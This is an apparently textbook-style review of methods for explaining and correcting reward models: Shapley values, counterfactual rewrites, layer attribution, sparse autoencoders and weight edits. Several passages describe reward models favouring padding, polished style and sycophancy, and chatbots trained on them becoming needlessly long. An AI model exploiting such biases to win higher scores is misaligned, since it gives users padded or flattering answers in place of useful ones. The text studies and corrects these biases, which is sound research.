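If the method were applied directly to a comparison, it would treat the daylight in each flat as a separate attribute, and the results could change with the order of the flats. *Explaining Preferences with Shapley Values* (Hu, Chau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Pref-SHAP to avoid this. Pref-SHAP hides an attribute in both options at once, so each attribute receives a single value, and swapping the options only reverses its sign. For a Bradley–Terry model that scores each option by a weighted sum of its attributes, the interventional version gives each attribute the value θᵢδᵢ, its weight times the difference between the options on that attribute. But Hu and colleagues used the conditional version by default, so in the flats example Pref-SHAP would give daylight half the credit.

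Pref-SHAP can also explain circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because Hu and colleagues applied it to a model that scores each pair directly. In one test, they created three groups of items and used a different attribute to decide the contests between each pair of groups. Pref-SHAP identified the attribute that decided contests between the first two groups, but ordinary Shapley values, applied to a model that gives each item a single score, did not.

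The results are harder to judge when the right answer isn't known. Hu and colleagues analysed 106 contests between male dwarf chameleons and reported that a larger jaw made a chameleon less likely to win, which an earlier Bradley–Terry analysis had not found. Their model predicted the winners better than one that placed the chameleons on a single scale (0.92 against 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but nobody tested the effect of jaw size directly. Pref-SHAP can also divide a prediction among features just as neatly when the model predicts poorly. Hu and colleagues used it to explain the tennis player Novak Djokovic's defeats with a model that scored only 0.58 on the same measure.

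### What the reward models had learned

In PRISM, the strongest predictor of how well the reward models did on a pair was which chatbots had written the responses. The reward models never saw the chatbots' names, so they must have responded to something in the text. Their ranking of the 21 chatbots was close to the participants'. They predicted choices well when a popular chatbot's response won, and much worse on held-out pairs when it lost.

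Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to recognise the styles of popular chatbots. But popular chatbots may also write better responses, in which case a reward model that judged only quality would favour them too. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that their study measured only associations, so it cannot separate these explanations. Rewriting one chatbot's response in the style of another could help to do so.

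Community Alignment offered no such shortcut, because one model wrote every response. The reward models did much worse on held-out choices by people who had not studied beyond secondary school. Almost all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, aimed at including more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between their English or choice of topics and those of other participants, and suggest that the reward models had memorised a trace of how the data were collected. Whatever the cause, a single accuracy figure for the whole dataset would hide how much less accurately the models predicted this group's choices.

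The reward models also memorised the wrong pairs, those where the person strongly preferred one response. In both datasets, the probability they gave to the person's choice rose steeply with the strength of the preference for training pairs, but much less for held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would handle obvious choices with general rules and memorise only close or controversial ones. Bradley–Terry training doesn't encourage this, because the loss keeps falling as the score gap on an easy pair widens, from 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4. For PRISM, the researchers had also built the strength of preference into the training formula, which may account for part of the pattern. They didn't do this for Community Alignment, but there they had to estimate the strength of preference from prompts that several people had seen.

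On held-out pairs, the reward models relied heavily on simple rules that favoured longer, more complex responses and responses that did what the user asked. They predicted people's choices well when those choices followed the rules and badly when people preferred a short answer or a refusal. They could learn such exceptions only by memorising them. The preference for length appeared in PRISM despite the 50-word limit. However, length and complexity alone explained almost none of the variation, so the evidence that they matter depends on the analysis that combined them with the other features.

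Sycophancy mattered little overall. The reward models were worse at predicting people's choices on held-out pairs when people preferred a response that accepted their framing of a question without challenge. These models had evidently not learned a general rule of scoring responses higher for accepting the user's framing, although the GPT-4o incident might suggest they would.

The Shapley values behind these findings describe the small network that predicted the reward models' performance, and only indirectly the reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues call their values conditional and cite the general-purpose algorithm from the original SHAP paper. But Kumar and colleagues point out that in practice this algorithm computes something close to the interventional version. The difference could matter here because chatbots differ in response length and how often they refuse, and the two versions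 would divide the credit between these features differently.

The reward models were also small, with about 1 billion parameters each, and training adjusted an added set of parameters about 2% as large. Verhoeven and colleagues trained them for three passes through the data to bring out memorisation, although accuracy peaked after one. It fell from 65% to 63% for PRISM and from 72% to 69% for Community Alignment. When they repeated a reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, the memorisation scores correlated strongly with the earlier ones, and in PRISM the same groups of features were the most important. They caution that these results may not hold for models with more than 10 billion parameters.

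### Why held-out accuracy cannot serve as an audit

Suppose people prefer the longer of two responses 65% of the time, because longer responses are often more complete. One reward model scores responses only by length. Another scores them by completeness, but with enough errors that it also predicts 65% of choices. Their accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source won't distinguish them. But if developers use them to train chatbots, the length model will reward padding, while the other will reward fuller answers.

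A better test uses data in which a shortcut no longer predicts people's preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out whole groups of users, or every response from certain chatbots, instead of choosing test pairs at random. They cite the benchmark RewardBench 2, on which reward models did markedly worse after its developers removed prompts similar to those in common training data.

Even this kind of test detects only the shortcuts its designers thought to test for. It also measures how often a model was right, which gives users and developers nothing specific to contest or correct. To find out whether a reward model relies on length, someone has to change only the length of a response and see whether the score changes.

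## Explaining one preference by rewriting the options

A counterfactual rewrite is a copy of an option with one attribute changed and the rest kept as similar as possible. Rewrites let researchers test an explanation of a single preference. If a reward model favours a response because it answers the question directly, adding a direct answer to the losing response should raise its score, and removing the direct answer from the winning response should lower its score. Anyone who can submit text to the model and read its scores can run both tests, whereas intervening on a network's internals requires access to them.

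*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the two tests to check explanations in ordinary language and then to train a language model to write better ones.

### Both tests on one pair

One prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" The losing response first describes cattle as grass-eating mammals and mentions flight only later, while the winning response opens by stating that cattle cannot fly. The proposed explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that answer directly before giving any context.

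| Response | Rewrite | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loser | Add "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start | 0.297 | 3.031 | +2.734 |
| Winner | Give the reasons first and the answer after them | 7.062 | 5.750 | −1.312 |

Both scores moved as predicted, so the explanation passed. But the improved loser still scored well below the original winner, and the weakened winner still scored well above the original loser. Directness therefore seems to explain only part of the 6.765-point gap between the original responses.

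The first rewrite made the losing response more direct, but it also gave a clear, correct answer where the original had muddled the facts by describing cattle as having wings. Some of the 2.734 points may therefore reflect clarity. The second rewrite is the cleaner test of directness because it mostly reordered what was already there.

Tests like these can expose a bad reason for a preference. One response to the problem 2v − 24 + 26 = 0 gave two steps and the answer v = 24, while another gave only the answer v = 4. Both answers are wrong, because v is −1. A different reward model scored the first response at 4.812 and the second at 2.391. Removing the step-by-step explanation cut the first score by 3.586, putting it below the second. A developer could contest this preference by arguing that the steps were wrong and deserved no credit.

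### From a fixed list to learned explanations

An earlier method, from *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), started with a fixed list of 15 attributes, such as correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. The researchers had a language model find the words in each response that were relevant to an attribute, then edit around them to make the preferred response worse or the other better. They recorded whether each edit reversed the reward model's preference. They found a reversing edit for both responses in 69% of comparisons in a dataset about harmlessness, but in only 33% in a dataset with much longer responses.

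Their method can distinguish between models that agree for different reasons. In one example, two reward models both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number to one that tried to identify its owner. The first model reversed its preference after any of five edits, including one that only made the response less assertive. The second reversed only when the response became less sensitive or less informative. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for its choice. Only the second model's training data included the harmlessness dataset.

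A list of broad attributes cannot express an explanation as specific as "answers the question before giving context". RewardExplainer therefore trains a language model, the explainer, to propose its own explanations:

1. GPT-4o reads pairs of responses and suggests why the reward model preferred one of them. Each suggestion must name a single behaviour that a small edit could add or remove. The explainer learns to imitate these suggestions from 4,825 examples.
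2. The explainer writes several sets of suggestions for each of 4,000 pairs. Another language model checks that the behaviour is clear in the winner and weak or absent in the loser, marks the phrases that show it, and edits both responses around those phrases.
3. The reward model scores the edited responses. A suggestion passes if the loser's score rises and the winner's falls, by any amount.
4. The explainer trains on comparisons between suggestions that passed both tests and suggestions that did not, which makes the first kind more probable.

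The last step is itself a form of preference training, with the test results in place of human choices.

### Most plausible explanations fail

He and colleagues evaluated the method on 300 new pairs, with three explanations per pair, and used a different language model for the rewriting. The table shows the share of explanations that passed both tests for three public reward models. The ranges cover explainers built on three language models.

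| Source of the explanations | FsfairX | Skywork | RM-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues' list | 21% | 23% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, unaided | 36% | 35% | 38% |
| Explainer, before step 4 | 32–33% | 25–28% | 36–40% |
| Explainer, after step 4 | 44–48% | 38–41% | 43–45% |

Nearly two-thirds of GPT-4o's explanations failed, as did more than half of those from the trained explainer. Yet most of them described real differences between the responses. When a language model guessed the reward model's choice using one explanation as its only criterion, it was right 75–79% of the time with GPT-4o's explanations and 82–92% of the time with the trained explainer's. Many explanations therefore pointed to the correct winner without naming something that moved the score in both directions. A developer who acts on an untested explanation may end up correcting a preference the reward model doesn't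 have. The same caution applies to the rubrics in Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026). *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* trained written rubrics to reproduce a reward model's choices but did not test each criterion by rewriting.

Passing is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because any change in the right direction counts. Edits that moved each score up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time, so some of the explanations that passed probably did so by chance.

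The comparison with Jiang and colleagues is somewhat unfair, because GPT-4o picked three attributes from their list for each pair, and an attribute such as "complexity" does not specify whether more of it raises or lowers the reward model's score. The comparison with GPT-4o is fairer and shows a modest advantage. Over three training runs for RM-Mistral, the explainer's pass rate was about 6 percentage points higher than GPT-4o's.

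### When a rewrite changes too much

All these results depend on the rewriter changing only the named attribute, which language models often fail to do. In another of He and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "why are waves always on land", and the explanation is that the reward model gives higher scores to responses that invite the user to specify a type of wave. The rewriter added such an invitation to the losing response by replacing an irrelevant question about water waves on the moon, and the score rose by 2.468. Removing the invitation from the winning response lowered its score by only 0.313, so much of the rise may have come from removing the irrelevant question.

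Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a correction that rewrites each response twice. The first rewrite changes the attribute and the second changes it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other and leave out the original, so that both texts carry the rewriter's side effects. Let R be the reward model's score, Re(y, 1) the response y rewritten to have the attribute, and Re(y, 0) the response rewritten to lack it. For a response that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

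δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

and for a response that starts without it,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of δ over all responses estimates how much the attribute adds to the score.

Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote the reviews, it corrected the spelling without being asked.

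| Version of one review | Starts with a vowel | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Poor | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | Corrected | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | Corrected | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, wrongly suggesting that an opening vowel lowers the reward. Comparing the two rewrites gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, the right answer. As Reber and colleagues added more mistakes to the reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

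They proved that the correction is right on average under two assumptions. First, the side effects must not depend on which way the rewriter is changing the attribute. Length may break this assumption, because a rewriter has to invent material to lengthen a text but only has to cut to shorten it. Second, the side effects must add to the score without altering the attribute's own effect. If friendliness raises the score only when the spelling is good, the double rewrite will measure its effect in well-spelled responses and miss that it doesn't raise the score in the others. Some attributes also don't suit a given text. When GPT-4o rewrote a neutral question about folding clothes to be positive and then negative again, the result included the phrase "annoyingly the same size".

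The correction can change conclusions about real reward models. Simply comparing long responses with short ones suggested a much larger effect of length than the double rewrite did, and Reber and colleagues think the supposed bias towards length may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. This is a reason to be cautious about the preference for length that Verhoeven and colleagues inferred from associations in their data.

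RewardExplainer does not use the double rewrite, but it requires an explanation to pass in both directions, which gives some protection against side effects. Suppose an attribute is worth e points and the side effects of every rewrite change the score by s points. Adding the attribute changes the loser's score by e + s, and removing it changes the winner's by s − e. The explanation passes both tests only if e is greater than the absolute value of s. If every rewrite also corrects spelling, and this adds 2 points, an irrelevant attribute still fails, but so does an attribute worth 1 point. Some of the failed explanations may therefore have been correct. A wrong explanation can still pass if the two rewrites have different side effects.

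He and colleagues also had two language models rate the quality of the rewrites for 50 pairs. The average ratings were above 9 out of 10, but one of the two models had written the rewrites. *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, warns that a rewrite can pass its checks and still change relevant content. Because checks cannot remove all such errors, it recommends keeping them small compared with the intended change.

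### Correcting a reward model with rewrites

He and colleagues next used the explainer to find and reduce biases. They took 50 response pairs for each reward model and kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model's preference for that pair differed from people's. For RM-Mistral, they found six suspected biases: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's context, broadening the topic, sounding decisive, and adding precise statements of uncertainty.

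To build training data, they took human-judged pairs and used GPT-4o to add one of the biases to the rejected response. GPT-4o also checked that the preferred response was still better. They then trained the reward model on 528 to 811 of these pairs and an equal number of ordinary ones, so that it would learn to score the better response higher despite the bias added to the other. They trained a control version on the same total number of pairs, all of them ordinary. Each cell below gives the score before training, after the control training and after the targeted training.

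| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
| Skywork | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to superficial features, and JudgeBench tests general ability. Targeted training did best on both bias benchmarks for all three models, although Skywork barely improved. It also slightly lowered JudgeBench scores for two of the models. On RewardHackBench, the ordinary data alone produced more than half of each model's gain. The targeted data made more difference on JudgeBiasBench, at least for FsfairX and RM-Mistral.

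These benchmarks do not show whether the named biases went away. Several of RM-Mistral's six biases concern style, yet in RewardHackBench's style category, targeted training did no better than training on ordinary data for any of the models. Repeating the rewrites on the retrained models would test this more directly by showing whether padding a response still raises its score.

A developer also has to decide whether a preference is a bias. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge the same rewritten pairs as the models. The models strongly preferred responses formatted as lists, and people usually did too. But for jargon and vagueness, reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

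Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had an added bias. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the training weakened preferences that had not been stronger than people's own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias may also shift training pressure onto others.

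### Interactions, missing attributes and cost

Changing one attribute at a time can mislead when attributes interact. Suppose a response earns 2 points if it has an example, a source, or both, and the preferred response has both. Removing either one alone leaves the score unchanged, so neither appears to matter, although removing both would lower the score by 2 points.

The size of each score change doesn't measure its share of the credit either. He and colleagues give three explanations for why a reward model preferred one of two answers to the question "How many legs does a MacBook have?" The answers' scores differed by 6.734 points. Adding the three behaviours to the rejected answer one at a time raised its score by a total of 12.757 points, while removing them from the preferred answer one at a time lowered its score by a total of 3.305. Shapley values would divide the credit consistently,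 but covering every combination of attributes would require 8 versions of a response for three attributes and 32,768 for Jiang and colleagues' fifteen.

Effects also depend on the prompt. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a larger Skywork model strongly preferred lists in how-to guides but had no such preference across a broad mixture of prompts. For RM-Mistral, He and colleagues grouped the explanations from 100 pairs into 15 general patterns. One was a preference for plain answers without digressions, and another was for answers that add background and wider implications. Both may be right for different questions, but a developer can't tell from the list when each applies.

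Rewriting can only test attributes that someone, or some model, has proposed. Wang and colleagues tried to widen the search by having a language model propose attributes, test them with rewrites and then suggest variations on the most promising. One sampled response contained a typing error, which led the search from spelling mistakes to repeated words, extra spaces and finally triple spaces between words. The Skywork model often scored responses higher when they had triple spaces. In a separate test with biases the researchers had planted, the first round of proposals worked best when the attribute was common in the sampled responses but far from universal. A bias towards something no sampled response contains could easily be missed. It might also do little harm, since a chatbot that never writes triple spaces can't learn that they raise its score.

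An explanation takes more work if it has to be tested. Jiang and colleagues' method makes 30 rewrites to explain one comparison. A trained explainer generates its explanations in a single pass, but a developer still needs two rewrites to check one before relying on it, and He and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each reward model. Rewriting is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for a chatbot's users, who normally cannot see the reward model's scores and so cannot run the tests.

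## Reading and editing a reward model's internal features

Rewriting tests a reward model from the outside. Someone who has the model's weights can also examine the calculation behind a score, and can change a preference by altering the weights directly. Most reward models represent the prompt and response as a list of numbers, h, and compute the score as

r = w·h + b,

where w is a fixed list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. This is the same kind of weighted sum as in the example of the flats, except that the entries of h have no names.

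### Splitting a score among the layers

In the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward, a public reward model, h has 4,096 numbers, which 32 layers build up in turn. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes one position at a time. All 64 components add their outputs to a running total, and h is the final total at the last token (a word or part of a word). Since h is a sum, the score is one too:

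r = w·(starting value) + w·(output of component 1) + … + w·(output of component 64) + b.

Suppose h has two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. The starting value is (1, 0), the first component adds (0, 1) and the second adds (2, 1), so h is (3, 2). The score is 6 − 2 = 4, which is the sum of 2 from the starting value, −1 from the first component and 3 from the second.

Nadaf (2026) released software for this split in *reward-lens* and tried it on Skywork-Reward and another public model, ArmoRM. Both models rescale h just before applying w, and Nadaf treats that step as part of w. ArmoRM combines 19 scores in proportions that depend on the prompt, so its split uses an average of 19 weight vectors and is approximate.

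In both models, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of the 200 response pairs in each of three categories. In Skywork-Reward, the gap between the preferred and rejected responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. A developer might conclude that the model forms its preferences in the last few layers and should be corrected there.

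### Swapping a component's activity

A component's contribution counts only what it adds to the score directly. Later components also read the running total, so an early component can affect the score through them. Activation patching measures the whole effect by experiment:

1. Run the model on both responses and record the output of every component.
2. Run it on the preferred response again, but replace one component's output with the one recorded for the rejected response.
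3. Let the later layers recompute, and measure how much the score changes.

Nadaf did this for all 64 components, then ranked them once by the size of their contributions and once by the size of their effects when swapped. The table shows the correlation between the two rankings, which would be 1 if they were identical and about 0 if they were unrelated.

| Category | Skywork-Reward | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
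| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

For Skywork-Reward's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points), but swapping them had almost no effect. The largest effects came from swapping the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53 points) and the first attention component (6.09).

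Nadaf attributes this to redundancy in the network. Suppose component A adds 3 points to the score, and a later component B adds 3 points only if A's are missing. Removing A then leaves the score unchanged because B replaces the missing points, so A has a contribution of 3 and an effect of 0. An early component that detects where sentences end may add nothing directly to the score, yet every later component may depend on it.

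Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP, however, because no later component can compensate. The way the software swaps activity may explain it. Two responses usually differ in length, and the software copies activity position by position until the shorter text ends. The score depends on the last token, so if the rejected response is shorter, a swap in the last MLP does not reach that token and cannot change the score. In the first layer, the same procedure gives later layers a mixture of two texts. Skywork-Reward's scores for preferred and rejected responses in the helpfulness category differed by 6.4 points on average, so an effect of 30 points suggests that the mixture resembled neither response.

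Each correlation also comes from a single pair, the first in its category, and three pairs, each scored by two models, are too few to show how far components' contributions and effects usually diverge. The two are different quantities, so a developer who wants to know a component's effect has to measure it. Measuring effects by swapping all 64 components takes about half an hour per pair, while calculating their contributions takes ten seconds.

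### Sparse autoencoders

Even a developer who finds the right component is left with thousands of unnamed numbers. One reason they are hard to name is that a network can represent more features than it has numbers, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover those features:

1. An encoder turns the list of numbers into a much longer list, with one entry for each possible feature.
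2. It keeps the few largest entries and sets the rest to zero.
3. A decoder multiplies each remaining entry by that feature's own list of numbers, called its decoder vector, and adds up the results to rebuild the original list.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the squared difference between the original and rebuilt lists as small as possible.

When several combinations of features would produce the same activity, the limit on active features can determine which one the autoencoder uses. Suppose three features have the decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activity (2, 2) could be two units of the first feature plus two of the second, or two units of the third alone. An autoencoder that allows only one active feature will use the third. Like the ridge penalty in the example of the flats, the limit is a rule for breaking ties, and the network may not divide the activity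 up the same way.

Developers don't specify which features an ordinary sparse autoencoder should learn. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore warns that a developer who wants to remove a particular bias may not find a feature for it.

### Reward models built on described features

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model, SARM, whose score is a weighted sum of such features. They trained an autoencoder on the activity of a Llama 3 language model's middle layer at the ends of sentences. They then removed the layers above that one, froze the encoder and gave each feature a single weight. They trained those weights and the lower layers on about 80,000 preference pairs in the usual way. The largest version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

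GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature based on passages that activated it. The weight is negative for a feature described as "Harmful actions and advice" and positive for one described as "Ethical considerations". An operator can therefore read a score as a list of described features and object to one of them.

The descriptions are loose, though. One passage listed under "Ethical considerations" is a stock closing line inviting the user to ask more questions, so the model may be rewarding a polite ending. Another feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and its description doesn't cover whether the calculations are right.

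The largest version of SARM has a readable last step and still scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2, while an ordinary Skywork reward model with nearly twice as many parameters scored 71.8. SARM did worse on safety (91.3 against 94.2) and slightly worse on factual accuracy. When Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the trained encoder with a random one of the same size, the overall score fell to 68.4. The two smaller versions scored only 62.5 and 64.2.

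In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used published autoencoders to build reward models from about 1,000 labelled pairs. For each task, they found the 128 features that were active more often in preferred responses and the 128 active more often in rejected ones. They measured how far the language model's activity pointed along each of the 256 decoder vectors, and trained a small network to turn those measurements into a score. Because this network isn't a weighted sum, one can no longer simply divide the score among the features.

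The table compares the accuracy of this design with that of the same small network given other inputs.

| Input | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected decoder vectors | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| All the original numbers | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |

Using only the selected features was almost as accurate as using all the original numbers. But random directions came within three percentage points, so high accuracy is weak evidence that the selected features are the reasons behind the preferences. Chatbots trained on data filtered by SparseRM scored 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those trained on data filtered by the version that used all the original numbers.

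### Evidence that a description is right

To test whether SARM's features work as described, Zhang, Shi and colleagues changed the weight of one feature. They chose the feature whose activity was most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. The scores of preferred responses to safety prompts rose clearly, while the scores of all other responses hardly changed. They concluded that the features are causally controllable.

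Part of this result follows from the arithmetic of a weighted sum, in which increasing a feature's positive weight must raise the score of every response where the feature is active and cannot affect any other. The experiment therefore shows mainly where the feature is active. The comparison group also mixed unsafe responses with responses to every other kind of prompt, so a rise among the unsafe ones could have been hard to see. A better test of the feature's description would be to rewrite a response to make it safer and check whether the feature becomes more active.

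Adding a direction to a reward model's activity can change its scores even if the direction is mislabeled. Nadaf compared contrasting texts to find a direction in Skywork-Reward's activity for each of six concepts, then added each one and measured the score. Adding one unit of "confidence" raised the score by 0.77, and one unit of "hedging" raised it by 0.71, although a more confident text normally hedges less. "Agreement" raised the score most, by 1.00, yet in both pairs that tested sycophancy, the model scored flattering agreement below an honest correction. These directions may reflect something else that the texts had in common, such as being well written.

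*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a related problem with activation patching. In one published case, swapping activity along a direction changed a model's answer through a route the model had not been using. The survey concludes that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even when the account of how it works is wrong.

### Subtracting a direction from the final weights

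If a direction C in the activity represents an unwanted attribute, a developer can reduce its influence by changing only the final weights:

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

The fraction measures how strongly the weights point along C, and λ sets how much of that component to remove. This changes a response's score by −λ × (w·C)(h·C) / (C·C), so scores change more for responses whose activity h points further along C. At λ = 1, w′·C = 0, so moving a response's activity along C no longer affects its score.

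Suppose h has two entries, completeness and padding, and the model's weights are (2, 1). Longer responses tend to be both more complete and more padded, so the developer's estimate of the "length" direction is (1, 1). The table shows the scores of three responses as λ increases.

| λ | Weights | Full answer (3, 1) | Short answer (1, 0) | Padded answer (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 7 | 2 | 5 |
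| 0.5 | (1.25, 0.25) | 4 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 2 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 | −7 |

The original model scores the padded answer higher than an equally complete short one, and still does at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1 the ranking is right, but the edit has also removed three-quarters of the weight on completeness, and the full answer beats the short one by 0.5 instead of 5. At λ = 2 the short answer wins.

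*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to five public reward models. To deal with missing features, it reserved one sparse autoencoder feature for each of seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. Training tied each feature to a measurement of the text, such as its word count, and in most cases also to rewrites that added or removed the attribute. An extra feature absorbed changes common to all the rewrites, much as the double rewrite cancels a rewriter's side effects.

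For each attribute, they chose the λ that changed scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary held-out preferences by more than 2 percentage points. To correct a model for a new dataset, they ranked the attributes by how much each seemed to influence its scores and combined up to four edits. This step doesn't require anyone to label which responses are better.

The table gives average accuracy over the five models. The retrained models had additional training on pairs designed to reduce bias.

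| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

Editing beat retraining on average, although retraining did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five models. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu, Miao and colleagues built from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response and the longer one had at least as much formatting. A model that always chose the shorter response would score 100%. RM-Bench-Hard likewise contains only pairs in which the better response has the plainer style. The gains therefore show that the edits weakened preferences for length and style, but not that the edited models judge ordinary responses better. The rule for choosing λ allows them to judge slightly worse.

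Some side effects appeared in the benchmark results. One model's maths accuracy fell from 66.8% to 65.9%. Applying the sycophancy edit everywhere, without first checking which attributes mattered, lowered RM-Mistral's accuracy on all three benchmarks by 0.7 to 1.4 points but raised another model's by 3 to 11.5 points. Developers therefore can't assume an edit that worked on one reward model will work on another.

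Nadaf had left open whether editing the final weights would change a chatbot trained on the scores. Liu, Miao and colleagues tested this by training each of two small chatbots with the original RM-Mistral and, separately, with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5 judged their responses to 100 new prompts. Training with the original reward model raised the share of needlessly long responses from 53% to 74% for one chatbot and from 66% to 70% for the other. With the edited version, the shares were 58% and 55%, and the responses were about as good or better. The judge also found less sycophancy with the edited version, but for one chatbot the difference was 4 responses versus 8, too few to mean much.

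### Two directions for the same attribute

A developer can take C from the autoencoder in two ways. The obvious choice is the feature's decoder vector, which the autoencoder adds to the activity when the feature is on. Liu, Miao and colleagues instead used the covariance between the feature and the activity, which shows how the activity as a whole tends to vary with the attribute across real responses. With one edit per dataset, the covariance direction raised accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points on the three benchmarks, while the decoder vector raised it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6 points.

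The covariance direction includes everything that usually accompanies the attribute. In the example above, the direction was (1, 1) because padded responses tend to be more complete. A perfect decoder vector for padding would be (0, 1), and subtracting it would leave the weights at (2, 0), without changing the weight on completeness. Conditional and interventional Shapley values differ in a similar way. The covariance direction may do better on these benchmarks partly because it removes more than the named attribute, which would help whenever the worse response is also longer and more elaborate.

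Another of their experiments suggests that the features' names matter less than they seem to. With the full training method, each feature's correlation with the measured attribute averaged only 0.55. When the researchers removed the part of training that tied features to text measurements, the average fell to 0.17. The combined edits still raised accuracy by 7.1 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 13.7 on Arena-StyleConflict, but on JudgeBiasBench, which tests specific biases separately, the gain fell from 6.9 points to 2.8. An operator who reads "we removed the preference for confident language" may therefore be getting a useful correction that is inaccurately described.

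### Controls for a bias direction

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used stronger controls to study language models that write a score from 1 to 10 for each answer. They added cues that should not matter, such as a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Negative notes about other reviewers' opinions lowered the average score that one Llama model gave by 1.56 points. By comparing the model's internal activity with and without a cue, they found a direction in that activity for the corresponding bias.

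Adding the direction to the activity for a clean answer lowered its score, as the cue had done, and subtracting it from the activity for a biased answer brought the score most of the way back. A random direction of the same length had less than a tenth of the effect. The direction for a different bias had about 40 to 50% of the effect, so the biases partly overlap. These controls make it unlikely that the scores changed only because the researchers had disturbed the model.

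Xu and colleagues call the experiment a causal probe rather than a method of removing bias, because it shows that the direction is enough to shift scores but not that the judge normally relies on it. The directions may also be useful for inspection. On three benchmarks not used to find them, they predicted which answers the judge would mark down because of a cue. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

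### Many edits fit the same correction

Knowing where a model represents something is not enough to determine how to change it. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue this about editing facts in language models in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*. Many different edited models will give the new answer to the question the developer wanted to change, but their answers to all other questions can differ.

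MEMIT is an editing method based on the finding that middle layers look up facts using the representation of the subject. Suppose a developer uses it to change the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The finding is consistent with the edit changing only that fact, but also with the edit making the model answer "Rome" whenever the tower comes up. In one study, three language models edited with MEMIT gave the new answer a higher probability than the correct one on 70 to 75% of questions about other facts about the same subject.

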